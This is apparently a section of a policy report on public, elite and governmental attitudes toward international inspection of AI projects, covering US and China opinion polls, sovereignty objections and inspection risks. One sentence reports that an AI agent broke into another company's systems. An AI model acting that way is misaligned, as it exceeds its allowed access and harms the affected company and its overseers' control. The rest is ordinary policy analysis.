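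The researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. The first group reads three harmless statements, and each person reports how many they agree with, but not which ones. The second group does the same with those three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the national government". Suppose people in the first group agree with 1.5 statements on average and people in the second with 2.2. Because the groups are random, the difference of 0.7 should come from the sensitive statement, so about 70 percent of people agree with it. If 90 percent say they agree when asked directly, the estimate of self-censorship is about 20 percentage points.

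The method is imprecise. With 1,000 people in each group, the estimate could easily be 8 points too high or too low. The experiment may also understate the problem, because people who fear online surveillance may distrust the disguise and give a safe answer anyway.

Estimates of self-censorship in Chinese polls vary widely. Nicholson and Huang's *Making the List* describes an early list experiment in a face-to-face national survey from 2012–13, which found only 4 percentage points more distrust than direct questioning did. The later *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* reports four list experiments in an online survey, which found gaps of 16 to 22 points.

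Researchers also disagree about who holds back. In the online experiments, self-censorship was most common among wealthy, urban, female and younger people. Shen and Truex's *In Search of Self-Censorship* uses an index based on how often people skip sensitive questions. It too finds more reticence among women, but also among older people and the lower and middle classes. Pollsters therefore can't correct the problem just by giving more weight to one group.

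These experiments measured support for the government, not opinions about AI, so their results apply best to questions that test loyalty. Li's finding that people in China trust their own government most is more open to doubt than the students' answers about a pause, because there was no obvious official position on a pause for students to repeat. Corvino and Li point out that their questions on government regulation and on cooperation with the United States had political implications. The answers to both matched the Chinese government's preferences, and students had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid.

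As a rough test, if self-censorship inflated each result by 22 points, the top of the range in the online experiments, support among students for government regulation would fall from 85 to 63 percent, support for compromise within the UN from 77 to 55 percent, and the share who thought safe AI required cooperation with the United States from 61 to 39 percent. The true distortion could be much smaller, but the last result is the least secure because it is the only one that would lose its majority.

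Some respondents may give the official answer for reasons other than fear. China Leadership Monitor describes a concern that people in China treat a survey as a test with right and wrong answers, partly because schools examine students on Communist Party ideology. The official answer on AI has become clearer since the student survey. At a forum in 2026, President Xi Jinping warned of loss of control and called for "a consensus-based global governance framework", according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). If a new poll found more support for global governance, some of the increase might come from respondents repeating Xi.

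Chinese polls still have some value. *Public Opinion in China*, from the American research institute CSIS, draws on Stanford research to argue that people in China hold varied views, including criticism of current policies, and will share them despite the risks. The AI polls offer some support for this. Students disagreed openly about a pause, and they ranked surveillance and loss of privacy as the most concerning risk of AI, a sensitive choice in a country whose government has invested heavily in surveillance.

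### Does public opinion constrain Beijing?

Chinese voters cannot reject a treaty or vote out the leaders who sign it, but public opinion could still affect treaties if leaders avoid agreements that would anger the public. The Asan Forum's *Domestic Factors in China's International Relations Discourse* describes a disagreement among Chinese scholars. Some think public opinion puts real pressure on foreign policy. Others think influence runs mostly the other way, with the government shaping what the public wants.

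Survey experiments give the bottom-up view some support. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe presented Chinese citizens with scenarios about territorial and maritime disputes. People disapproved more of inaction when the government had first made an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of vague threats that the government didn't carry out. By analogy, breaking a public promise never to admit foreign inspectors could draw public disapproval, while general talk about defending sovereignty would leave the government freer to make a deal. The analogy is loose, because backing down in a military dispute is more humiliating than accepting inspections that apply to both sides.

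If public pressure matters, it may not favor compromise. Weiss examined five surveys and concluded that Chinese attitudes were more hawkish than dovish, and that younger people may be more hawkish than older ones. But in the telephone poll, people aged 18 to 29 were the strongest supporters of shared global leadership. Young people may favor both a strong military and shared leadership, so age alone is a poor predictor of how they would view an AI agreement.

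The government also has considerable power to change opinion. Yue (2021), in *Harnessing the Masses*, finds that the state strongly influences the political agenda and can mobilize nationalism behind hawkish policies in favorable circumstances, such as territorial disputes. But Yue finds that blind patriotism and passive loyalty do not fully explain how the public responds.

In an experiment within the 2025 survey by Tsinghua University's CISS, reading news reports changed how people rated the United States. The average rating out of 100 was 41 among people who read no report, 35 among those who first read negative reports, 48 among those who read positive ones and 50 among those who read neutral ones. If short reports can make a difference of up to 15 points, a government with extensive control over the media could probably do a good deal to prepare the public for an agreement. However,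 the experiment measured opinion immediately after people read the reports, and views of a country may change more easily than views on letting its officials into sensitive sites.

How much freedom leaders have also depends on the issue. Stanford FSI's *A World Safe for Autocracy* summarizes Weiss's argument that the Communist Party's pursuit of sovereignty, security and development drives Chinese foreign policy. Beijing is assertive on core issues such as Taiwan and more flexible on peripheral ones such as UN peacekeeping. AI inspection would affect all three goals because it would admit outsiders, expose secrets and possibly slow an important industry. It therefore looks closer to a core issue, though leaders who feared losing control of AI might decide they needed an agreement for security.

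A Chinese negotiator could also use public opinion in bargaining, refusing a demand on the grounds that the public would not accept it, much as an American negotiator might point to the Senate. But the claim would be harder to believe coming from Beijing. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* finds that the Chinese government has little control over how much weight foreign observers give its domestic opinion in a crisis, and that Australians were the most skeptical of those surveyed.

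## Do elites think differently from the public?

Educated, well-paid people give much the same answer as everyone else when researchers ask whether AI rules should be national or international. But no known survey has asked legislators, their staff or diplomats, who would help negotiate or approve an inspection agreement, whether they would admit foreign inspectors to AI sites. The nearest evidence comes from American national security experts, most of whom favor arms control for AI weapons but have less faith in international coordination than in any other safeguard.

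### High status and political power

In their seven-country experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 "non-elite" respondents, who had none of the three. The comparison leaves out about 6,200 people in between. This definition captures social status rather than influence on policy, so a prosperous dentist would count as elite but a town councilor on a modest income might not.

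The preference for international over national rules was 1.5 percentage points stronger among elite respondents than among others, but the difference is not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval about −0.5 to +3.5 points). Elite respondents are therefore unlikely to favor international rules much less than others do. They could favor them noticeably more, since the upper end of the interval is larger than the 2.9-point preference in the whole sample. Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this comparison in advance, so it is more tentative than their main results.

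Elite respondents differed from the public on other features. Their preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and their preference for having government rather than technology firms write the rules was 8.6 points stronger. If people in power share these views, they may be comfortable with official inspectors but less convinced than the public that the danger justifies inspections.

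### National security and foreign policy experts

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Eighty-seven percent worked or had worked for the US government. Respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). They are much closer to "elites" in the sense of people who influence policy.

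Sixty-one percent said the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 10 percent said it should not, and 17 percent were uncertain. Most of the rest gave qualified support. Some doubted that anyone could design or enforce such an agreement, and some wanted non-binding norms first.

When asked separately about ways to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, 44 percent of the practitioners considered international coordination effective, the lowest figure for any option. About three-quarters considered testing and evaluating models effective. An official can want a treaty and still doubt that other countries would comply with it. Inspectors might reduce that doubt, but the practitioners were rating coordination in general and may not have had inspection in mind.

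Of the 42 people who answered an optional set of questions on nuclear weapons, 59 percent supported "AI-enhanced treaty verification". The phrase most naturally means using AI to help check nuclear treaties, so the result is not evidence of support for checking AI programs.

The sample may lean toward people who already worry about AI. The researchers recruited through professional networks, sent 350 invitations and offered $150 for a completed survey. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the work, has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The survey closed just before OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into another company's systems, so opinions may have changed since.

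Foreign policy experts are pessimistic about the emergence of strong international rules on AI. Brandt and Segal report 362 survey responses, collected from April to June 2026, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. The respondents were members of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research and membership organization, and of a related network of institutes. They predicted how coherent AI governance would be in 2035, on a scale where full coherence meant that all major countries followed common rules with enforcement mechanisms. More than 80 percent chose the lower half.

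These are forecasts, so an expert who wants a treaty may still expect none. But low expectations can matter, because officials may not spend time on an agreement they think will fail. More than 70 percent of the experts believed that a serious AI accident would push countries toward more coherent governance, so such an accident could quickly make them less pessimistic.

When asked how a binding multilateral agreement might begin, the experts most often named a deal between the United States and China. The public in the six-country experiment preferred agreements with many members. If the experts are right, voters might first have to judge an arrangement under which the two rivals inspect each other.

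### Researchers and professors

Inspectors would interview AI researchers, among others, and examine their work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports how much machine learning researchers trusted various organizations to shape advanced AI in the public interest. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organizations scored highest, averaging above 2.0. The European Union scored 1.98 and the UN 1.74, while the American and Chinese governments scored relatively low.

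The ratings concern power over AI, which goes well beyond a right to inspect it, and they predate ChatGPT. But they suggest that researchers would cooperate more willingly with a scientific inspectorate than with officials from a rival government, much as Americans in the Gallup survey preferred that independent experts test AI.

Axios, Generation Lab and Syracuse University asked 215 computer science professors at leading American universities which entity would be best to regulate AI. Newsio reports that 37 percent chose a new federal agency, 22 percent a global organization or treaty, and 16 percent Congress. The professors could pick only one answer, so some who chose the federal agency may also favor a treaty.

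The table compares these groups with the American public on similar subjects.

| Subject | American public | Elite group |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties on AI weapons | 74% supported a ban with UN inspection | 61% of practitioners wanted arms control agreements (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) |
| Who should regulate | 5% said international organizations should be most responsible for advanced technology | 22% of professors chose a global organization or treaty as the best regulator of AI (Newsio) |
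| Speed or safety | About 80% favored careful development and 20% rapid development | 32% of practitioners leaned toward safety, 29% toward speed, and 38% chose a balance (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) |

Practitioners appear less supportive of treaties than the public, and professors appear more internationalist. Both gaps are uncertain because the surveys offered different answer options. Practitioners could say they were uncertain or write in a condition, and among those who answered yes or no, 86 percent wanted arms control. The difference on speed may also come partly from the "balanced" option, which voters in the Fox News poll did not have.

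### Local officials, congressional aides and British MPs

Surveys of people in politics have mostly asked about domestic rules. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats.

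The gap between the parties halved in one year, from 32 to 16 points, which shows how fast politicians' opinions on AI can change. However, these were local officials, who have no vote on treaties, and the policies they rated were domestic. Fifty-two percent of them felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI in their positions.

Aides to members of Congress matter more for ratification, since they brief legislators and draft laws. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports a survey in which 57 percent of responding aides wanted a combination of federal and state AI rules, with almost no difference between the parties. This finding doesn't show whether aides think foreign governments should have a part in regulating AI.

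The average age of the 12,000 congressional aides is 27, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). A typical aide was born around the time Congress passed the 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, so most would probably depend on committee specialists, officials and lobbyists to explain an inspection treaty.

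People on Capitol Hill also have little confidence that Congress can pass major AI legislation. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 11 percent of a Capitol Hill panel thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass in the current Congress, compared with 43 percent for protections for children online. An inspection treaty would probably need legislation too, so it could face the same difficulty even with 67 votes in the Senate.

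*MP survey 2023* (2023), a YouGov survey of British Members of Parliament for the research group Appraise, reports that 44 percent were optimistic about AI and 23 percent felt they understood its implications. The survey is more than three years old and predates the 2024 general election, which replaced many of the MPs.

### What British and American politicians have said

Politicians choose whether to speak publicly about AI treaties, and campaigners encourage some of them to. These politicians' statements therefore show that a position has advocates, but not how many of their colleagues share it.

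More than 125 British lawmakers support a campaign to recognize superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security (Fortune, 2026). The campaign is run by ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, about three staff members worked directly on British parliamentary advocacy. They started with no contacts, and many politicians signed the group's statement after a meeting.

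That is an impressive result for a small team, and it suggests that politicians with no settled view can be open to persuasion. But the House of Commons has 650 members and the Lords has several hundred more, so the supporters are a small minority. They also endorsed a statement about danger, so we don't know from it what they would accept in response.

In *Superintelligent AI* (2026), Parallel Parliament's record of a Lords debate on 29 January, the Labour peer Lord Hunt asks about an international moratorium and thanks ControlAI for its support. He cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as proof that countries can reach agreements in difficult times. That treaty depends on inspectors, but someone can admire it as a diplomatic success without having considered what similar inspections would mean for British data centers.

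The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, that would require the government to seek an international agreement on superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law.

American legislators of both parties have supported limits on military AI, mostly through domestic law. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list proposals from the Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Elissa Slotkin, and a bipartisan House bill on human authority over autonomous weapons. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Congress can impose such limits on American forces without other countries' agreement, so a vote for them is weak evidence that a legislator would accept international inspection.

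Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, has emphasized international cooperation. In April 2026 he held a public discussion on it with two prominent Chinese experts, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan. Appearing with Chinese experts carries some political risk for an American senator, but it does not commit him to voting to admit Chinese inspectors.

### What people in AI companies have said

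Companies would have to open their buildings to inspectors, and their political weight is growing. Nearly 70 percent of the experts in Brandt and Segal's survey expected the leading AI laboratories to gain more political leverage from AI than any other non-state actor.

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They also wanted the US government to support an international effort to create the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues.

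Governments could hardly coordinate the pace of development without some way to check on each other, so the signatories' request implies an interest in verification. It does not commit them to supporting foreign inspectors, since "technical and governance tools" could mean remote monitoring. They also signed as employees, and their companies' owners may disagree with them.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for a US-led regulatory regime, Fortune reports. American companies might accept such a system more easily than a neutral world agency, but it would be harder to win support for it abroad, where many people do not trust the United States to regulate AI.

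### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

Senior Chinese figures have repeatedly called for global AI governance. MIRI, which campaigns for an international agreement to halt the most dangerous AI work, has collected many of their statements. It has an interest in showing that China would be a willing partner. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a widely accepted global framework "as soon as possible". At the discussion with Sanders, Xue Lan complained that existing agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be.

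None of the statements in the collection mentions admitting inspectors, and the closest ones are older. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, called for stronger "detection and evaluation" of AI throughout its life cycle, without saying who should do it. That October the foreign ministry supported UN discussions about creating an international institution to govern AI. Such an institution could employ inspectors or only hold conferences and publish standards.

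Chinese scholars have been more specific about what they want from the United States. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao 2026), by the deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University, proposes more dialogue between experts, channels for communicating about major AI incidents, joint discussions of safety testing, and military confidence-building measures. All of these would let each country learn only what the other chose to share about its AI programs.

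Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the same center, argues in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much mutual transparency in the near term. Sun adds that verification problems and a lack of trust make talks harder. Sun would therefore begin with less sensitive subjects and build on the two countries' existing agreement, which has no inspectors, that humans must control nuclear weapons.

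By this reasoning, inspection of the most advanced AI projects would come late, because both governments increasingly treat them as strategic assets. But diplomatic conditions have improved. In May 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Tsinghua center and the Brookings Institution, an American research organization, have also held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019.

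Some American analysts see China's interest in AI agreements as a trap. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) published an argument that Beijing favors arms control because it intends to cheat. According to this argument, American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that nobody in China did. The analysis compares the expected cheating to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet behavior during the Cold War.

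Like voters' distrust of Beijing, this is mainly an objection to agreements that rely on promises. Someone who accepts the argument might reject a compromise with light inspections and want either very intrusive inspections or no agreement at all.

### Can party leaders move their voters?

Most voters have never had to think about an AI inspection treaty. In such cases people often look to politicians they trust, a shortcut political scientists call an elite cue. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that when an issue divides the parties, people tend to follow their own party's politicians and rely less on the substance of the arguments.

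Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested the strength of such cues in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), a survey experiment on 24 policy issues with 4,531 Americans. They randomly varied whether participants learned the position of their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, and whether they read arguments and evidence for the opposite position. The leaders' positions changed people's opinions, often by more than the arguments did. But the arguments worked about equally well whether or not people knew their leader disagreed.

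If the same holds for AI inspection, a president's opposition would reduce support for a treaty, but voters would still be open to arguments for it. The Maryland survey's results would then be optimistic, because respondents read arguments on both sides but did not learn what party leaders thought.

Suppose that Republicans make up 45 percent of voters and that opposition from their leaders lowered Republican support for the treaty by 20 points, from the 71 percent in the Maryland survey to 51 percent. Overall support would fall by only 9 points, from 77 to 68 percent. But Republican senators would then answer to party voters who were almost evenly divided, and 34 senators are enough to block a treaty.

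Tappin and colleagues' experiment did not cover an AI treaty. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment with messages about an AI arms race is closer in subject, but none of the people quoted in those messages led a party. In a direct test, researchers would tell randomly chosen voters that their party's leader supported or opposed AI inspections, then compare their views with those of voters who were told nothing about the leader's position.

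### Do politicians know what voters want?

Public support for inspection can influence a legislator only if the legislator knows about it. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), Broockman and Skovron compared 3,765 American politicians' estimates of local opinion on nine issues with estimates based on large public surveys. In 2014, state legislative politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans' errors were larger.

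Broockman and Skovron suggest that part of the error may come from who contacts politicians, because Republican citizens were especially likely to contact legislators. Something similar could happen with AI inspection. Those who write to a senator about it would probably be the people with the strongest feelings and companies with a financial interest. A senator who heard mainly from opponents could easily underestimate support among ordinary voters.

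None of the nine issues concerned AI, and legislators might make the opposite error on this subject. A legislator who hears about AI mainly from a group such as ControlAI could come to believe that voters are demanding a treaty when most have barely thought about it. Researchers could test this by asking legislators to estimate support for the Maryland treaty among their own voters. They could compare the estimates with existing results, which show that 70 percent of voters in the most Republican districts supported it.

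Politicians who misread voters could also change what voters think. If Republican senators wrongly assumed that their supporters opposed inspection, they might speak out against it to please them. Some of those supporters would then come to oppose inspection because their leaders did.

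## Who opposes international inspection in the name of sovereignty?

The most organized opposition comes from American nationalists, who now include the White House. They object more consistently to international bodies than to inspection itself. Other sovereignty objections come from India, which opposes rules that bind some countries and not others, and China, which opposes interference in its affairs. Among American voters, perhaps one in seven to one in four firmly reject foreign authority over AI. Many others have doubts about it but would accept it as part of an agreement they liked.

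### From the Bricker Amendment to the pandemic rules

After the Second World War, many American conservatives feared that treaties could override the Constitution. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court had upheld a federal law protecting migratory birds because the law carried out a treaty, although courts had struck down similar laws that had no treaty behind them. Critics reasoned that a human rights treaty could extend federal power in the same way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Remembering the Bricker Amendment* traces much of the alarm to fear that such treaties would force the United States to end racial segregation.

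In January 1953, Senator John Bricker, an Ohio Republican, reintroduced a constitutional amendment to limit treaties. Sixty-four of the 96 senators sponsored it, the two-thirds needed for Senate passage. The American Legion and the American Medical Association also supported it.

One clause of the proposed Bricker Amendment would have barred any treaty that let a foreign power or international organization "supervise, control, or adjudicate" Americans' constitutional rights at home, or any other matter essentially within the country's domestic jurisdiction. In 1946 the United States had proposed an international agency with power to manage, inspect and license dangerous atomic work, a plan the Soviet Union rejected. President Eisenhower's attorney general, Herbert Brownell (1953), told senators that the inspections at the heart of that plan "clearly would conflict" with the amendment. International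 inspection of AI data centers would presumably have conflicted with it too.

A companion proposal would have put time limits on some agreements. The State Department's *Views of U.S. Departments and Agencies*, a secret summary from 1953, records a practical objection from the Mutual Security Agency, which handled foreign aid. The agency warned that other countries would not willingly give Americans rights of access without some assurance that the agreement would last. Any country that wants its inspectors admitted abroad has the same problem.

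In February 1954 the Senate rejected Senator John Bricker's version of a constitutional amendment limiting treaty powers by 50 votes to 42. A milder substitute failed even though senators favored it 60 to 31, one vote short of the required two-thirds. The substitute would not have banned international inspectors, because the Judiciary Committee had already dropped the clause on foreign supervision. A president who wanted an AI inspection treaty today would face political opposition and some legal limits, but no general constitutional ban.

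The John Birch Society, an anti-communist group founded in 1958, campaigned for the United States to leave the United Nations. Similar suspicions came up in 1963, when the Senate debated a treaty to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In an exchange recorded in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Senator Hartke raised the allegation that the treaty was a first step toward UN control, and Senator Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, firmly disagreed. The treaty provided for no inspectors, so an agreement can face the sovereignty objection even without them.

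Woods (1996) makes the conservative and libertarian case in *Globalism and Sovereignty*, where the central fear is that foreign bodies will sacrifice American self-government and liberties to "egalitarian and universalist political goals". On this view, an agency's first task matters less than what it may do later.

Fear of losing sovereignty helped keep the United States out of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The convention created an authority in Jamaica that licenses deep seabed mining and can require payments from mining companies. In 2012, 34 Republican senators said they would oppose the convention, enough to block approval, and the full Senate has never voted on it.

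Opponents of the World Health Organization's (WHO) pandemic agreement warned that it would let the WHO order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans. To answer that fear, the agreement members adopted in May 2025 includes a clause stating that nothing in it gives the WHO those powers. Two months later, the American government rejected a separate set of changes to international health rules, partly on grounds of sovereignty. Opponents of an AI treaty might similarly doubt that its inspectors could only observe and report.

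### The American position since 2025

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

Kratsios also called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The speech therefore objected both that international bodies are the wrong authority and that the danger does not justify giving them power. A serious AI accident could weaken the second objection without affecting the first.

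The administration thinks a country can be sovereign without building its own AI. Kratsios offered to help partners create "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, promoted "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, over national control of every layer of the technology supply chain (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Foreign governments may notice that this position protects the United States from outside authority while leaving them dependent on American companies.

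Supporters and critics agree that the US position is firm. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* welcomes Kratsios's speech as notice that the UN will not dictate American AI policy. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism*, which opposes the policy, notes that Trump has called global governance a form of "coercion and dominance".

The US administration has repeatedly rejected global governance of AI. In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios warned against subjecting AI to "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September the administration pressed G20 countries not to create new AI oversight institutions. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that Washington was opposing any body that could write rules, rather than proposing rules it preferred. Three weeks later,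 20 countries including Germany and Canada called for a global oversight body. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) reports that the United States abstained.

At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Bloomberg quoted him as saying "robust" instead of "globalist", which would make the remark an objection to strict rules from any source. Trump also promised not to allow "anything to control and stifle" the technology. That promise is broader than Kratsios's statement, which concerned international bodies and did not rule out a treaty under which American and Chinese officials inspect each other's sites.

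### Which organizations the United States left

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he began withdrawing the United States from the WHO and the Paris climate agreement. He withdrew it from the UN Human Rights Council soon afterwards. On 7 January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 more organizations, 31 of them part of the UN. In *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), the White House accuses many of them of promoting "global governance" and other programs that conflict with American sovereignty.

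*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) lists mostly bodies working on climate, development, culture and human rights. The list includes the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments report their weapons transfers, but not the IAEA or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the two organizations whose inspectors can already visit American nuclear and chemical sites.

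The US government reviewed its memberships for conflicts with American interests, and Trump's January order kept the country in both inspectorates. This is some of the best evidence that American nationalists in office can tolerate international inspection. However, according to the order, the review was continuing. It is also easier to remain in an old arrangement that mostly restrains other countries than to accept a new one that would affect America's leading companies.

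Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the general approach as cooperation "where it serves our people", in a statement quoted by Baehr of Fox News. By that standard, an inspection agreement might be acceptable if its benefits to the United States outweighed its drawbacks.

### Trump's own verification proposal

The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning germ weapons. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) quotes him promising "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had opposed verification for the treaty for more than two decades, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*.

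The proposal would use AI to check on biology, so it is not evidence that Trump would let anyone check on AI. But it shows that a president who attacks globalism can propose an international verification system in the same speech. In the 1950s the sovereignty movement tried to restrain a president who wanted freedom to make agreements. Now the president leads the movement, and if he made a deal, he could probably persuade many of its members to support it.

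Some would resist international inspection. *Trump Pushes UN-Backed AI System to Enforce Bioweapons Ban*, an article in the John Birch Society's magazine, The New American, attacked the idea in the movement's own terms. It imagines a system that searches hospital records, genetic databases and shipping data, warns of "a permanent regime of surveillance and control", and asks who would answer for a false accusation made by an algorithm.

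That criticism is awkward for researchers who hope to make AI inspection more acceptable by replacing people with software. Automated checks may reassure a company worried about secrets, but people who fear global surveillance may prefer a human inspector who checks an agreed list of items and leaves.

### Who would the inspectors answer to?

One objection to international inspection is that voters can replace a president whose regulators behave badly but cannot remove an international official in Vienna or The Hague. An international AI agency might be able to halt a project worth billions of dollars on evidence that the public never sees. In 1998, the law professor John Yoo raised a constitutional version of this objection to the Chemical Weapons Convention, arguing that its inspectors would exercise federal power without being American officers.

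The best reply to the sovereignty objection is that inspectors can report what they find and leave governments to decide what to do. Elected politicians would also approve the arrangement and could end it. Brownell explained in 1953 that a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty within American law, though the United States may then be breaking its promise to other countries.

This answers the objection fairly well for mutual inspections between governments, but less well for an agency that can itself order training runs to stop, because repealing a law takes far longer than obeying an order.

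Supporters of a treaty can also point out that voters do not choose the heads of AI companies. At the Security Council meeting where Kratsios spoke, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio warned against surrendering national sovereignty to companies or their models. According to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he also called for better verification technology, because countries that do not trust each other need agreements they can check.

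### Would inspections be unconstitutional searches?

The Fourth Amendment protects American people and businesses from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that even federal workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if an owner refuses to let them in. AI inspectors might want to examine network traffic, private user data and staff records, so they could intrude on many more people than inspectors at a chemical plant would.

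A treaty cannot remove these protections. Brownell cited a long series of cases placing treaties below the Constitution, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements cannot override the Bill of Rights. Inspectors could therefore obtain a warrant, as American law already provides for chemical inspections. For routine visits, a judge can usually approve a warrant without evidence of a crime if officials chose the site under a neutral plan.

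Property rights would also survive a treaty. One of Brownell's cases was a nineteenth-century opinion that a treaty could not take private property without fair compensation. A developer whose trade secrets leaked during an inspection might seek compensation from the American government on that principle, although payment would not undo the leak.

Warrants take time, which could defeat the purpose of a challenge inspection, and other countries could demand similar delays. So the constitutional objection is a good reason to write a treaty carefully, but it only weakly supports rejecting every possible inspection.

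### Could inspectors be spies?

The objection that inspections can be cover for spying is probably the strongest, partly because this has happened. In January 1999, American officials said that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi government. An American who remembers the case can reasonably expect China to try the same during inspections of AI facilities in Virginia.

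Managed access limits what inspectors see, and an agreement between two countries would expose each to the same risk. But AI secrets may be harder to hide from inspectors than warhead designs. An inspector can count warheads without learning how they work, whereas a valuable training method may be simple enough to describe in a sentence. Using software to carry out the inspection would help only if the software could withstand an attack by a major government.

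Even with equal access, one country can also lose more than the other. If American laboratories are ahead, Chinese inspectors could learn more from them than American inspectors could learn in China. Limiting visits to counting chips and checking power use would reduce this difference, but it would also reveal less about what the chips were doing.

### Do treaties bind open societies more?

American companies face independent courts, journalists, whistleblowers and financial disclosure rules. A Chinese company that had its government's approval to secretly break an agreement would have less to fear from these. The Biological Weapons Convention is the classic example of this risk. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program for years after joining it.

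Like voters' distrust of Beijing, this can also be an argument for inspection. Outsiders already know a good deal about large American AI projects from company announcements, leaks and public filings. They know less about secret Chinese ones, so a visit to a Chinese site would usually teach them more. The objection remains strong if the closed country can hide whole facilities or delay inspectors until the evidence is gone.

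The last two objections are hard to satisfy together. If the terms were equal, inspections intrusive enough to catch determined cheating in China could also expose secrets in America. Light inspections would protect those secrets but do less to prevent cheating. A critic who demands both complete certainty about China and complete secrecy at home is in effect rejecting any agreement.

### Populists who fear AI

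Some of Trump's allies are more worried about AI than his administration is. In May 2026 more than 60 of them, including former adviser Steve Bannon, asked the president to require government testing and approval of the most powerful models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that they compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and accused "unelected elites" at AI companies of experimenting on the public.

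Nationalists usually make that complaint about international officials, but here it supports more control by the US government. The proposals in the Axios report involve American tests and approval, with no mention of an international body.

Bannon has taken at least two positions that have conflicting implications for a treaty. In September 2025 he called for the United States to "hard decouple" from China, Stepman (2025) reported for The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Someone who holds that view would probably dislike having Chinese officials in American data centers. But countries can inspect each other without being friendly or trading much, as the missile inspections of the 1980s showed.

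Bannon also signed a declaration calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a consensus that it is safe, according to AI Productivity's *Pro-Human AI Declaration Unites Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Against AI Monopolies*. Such a ban would work only if China stopped too, and decoupling would provide no way to check that it had.

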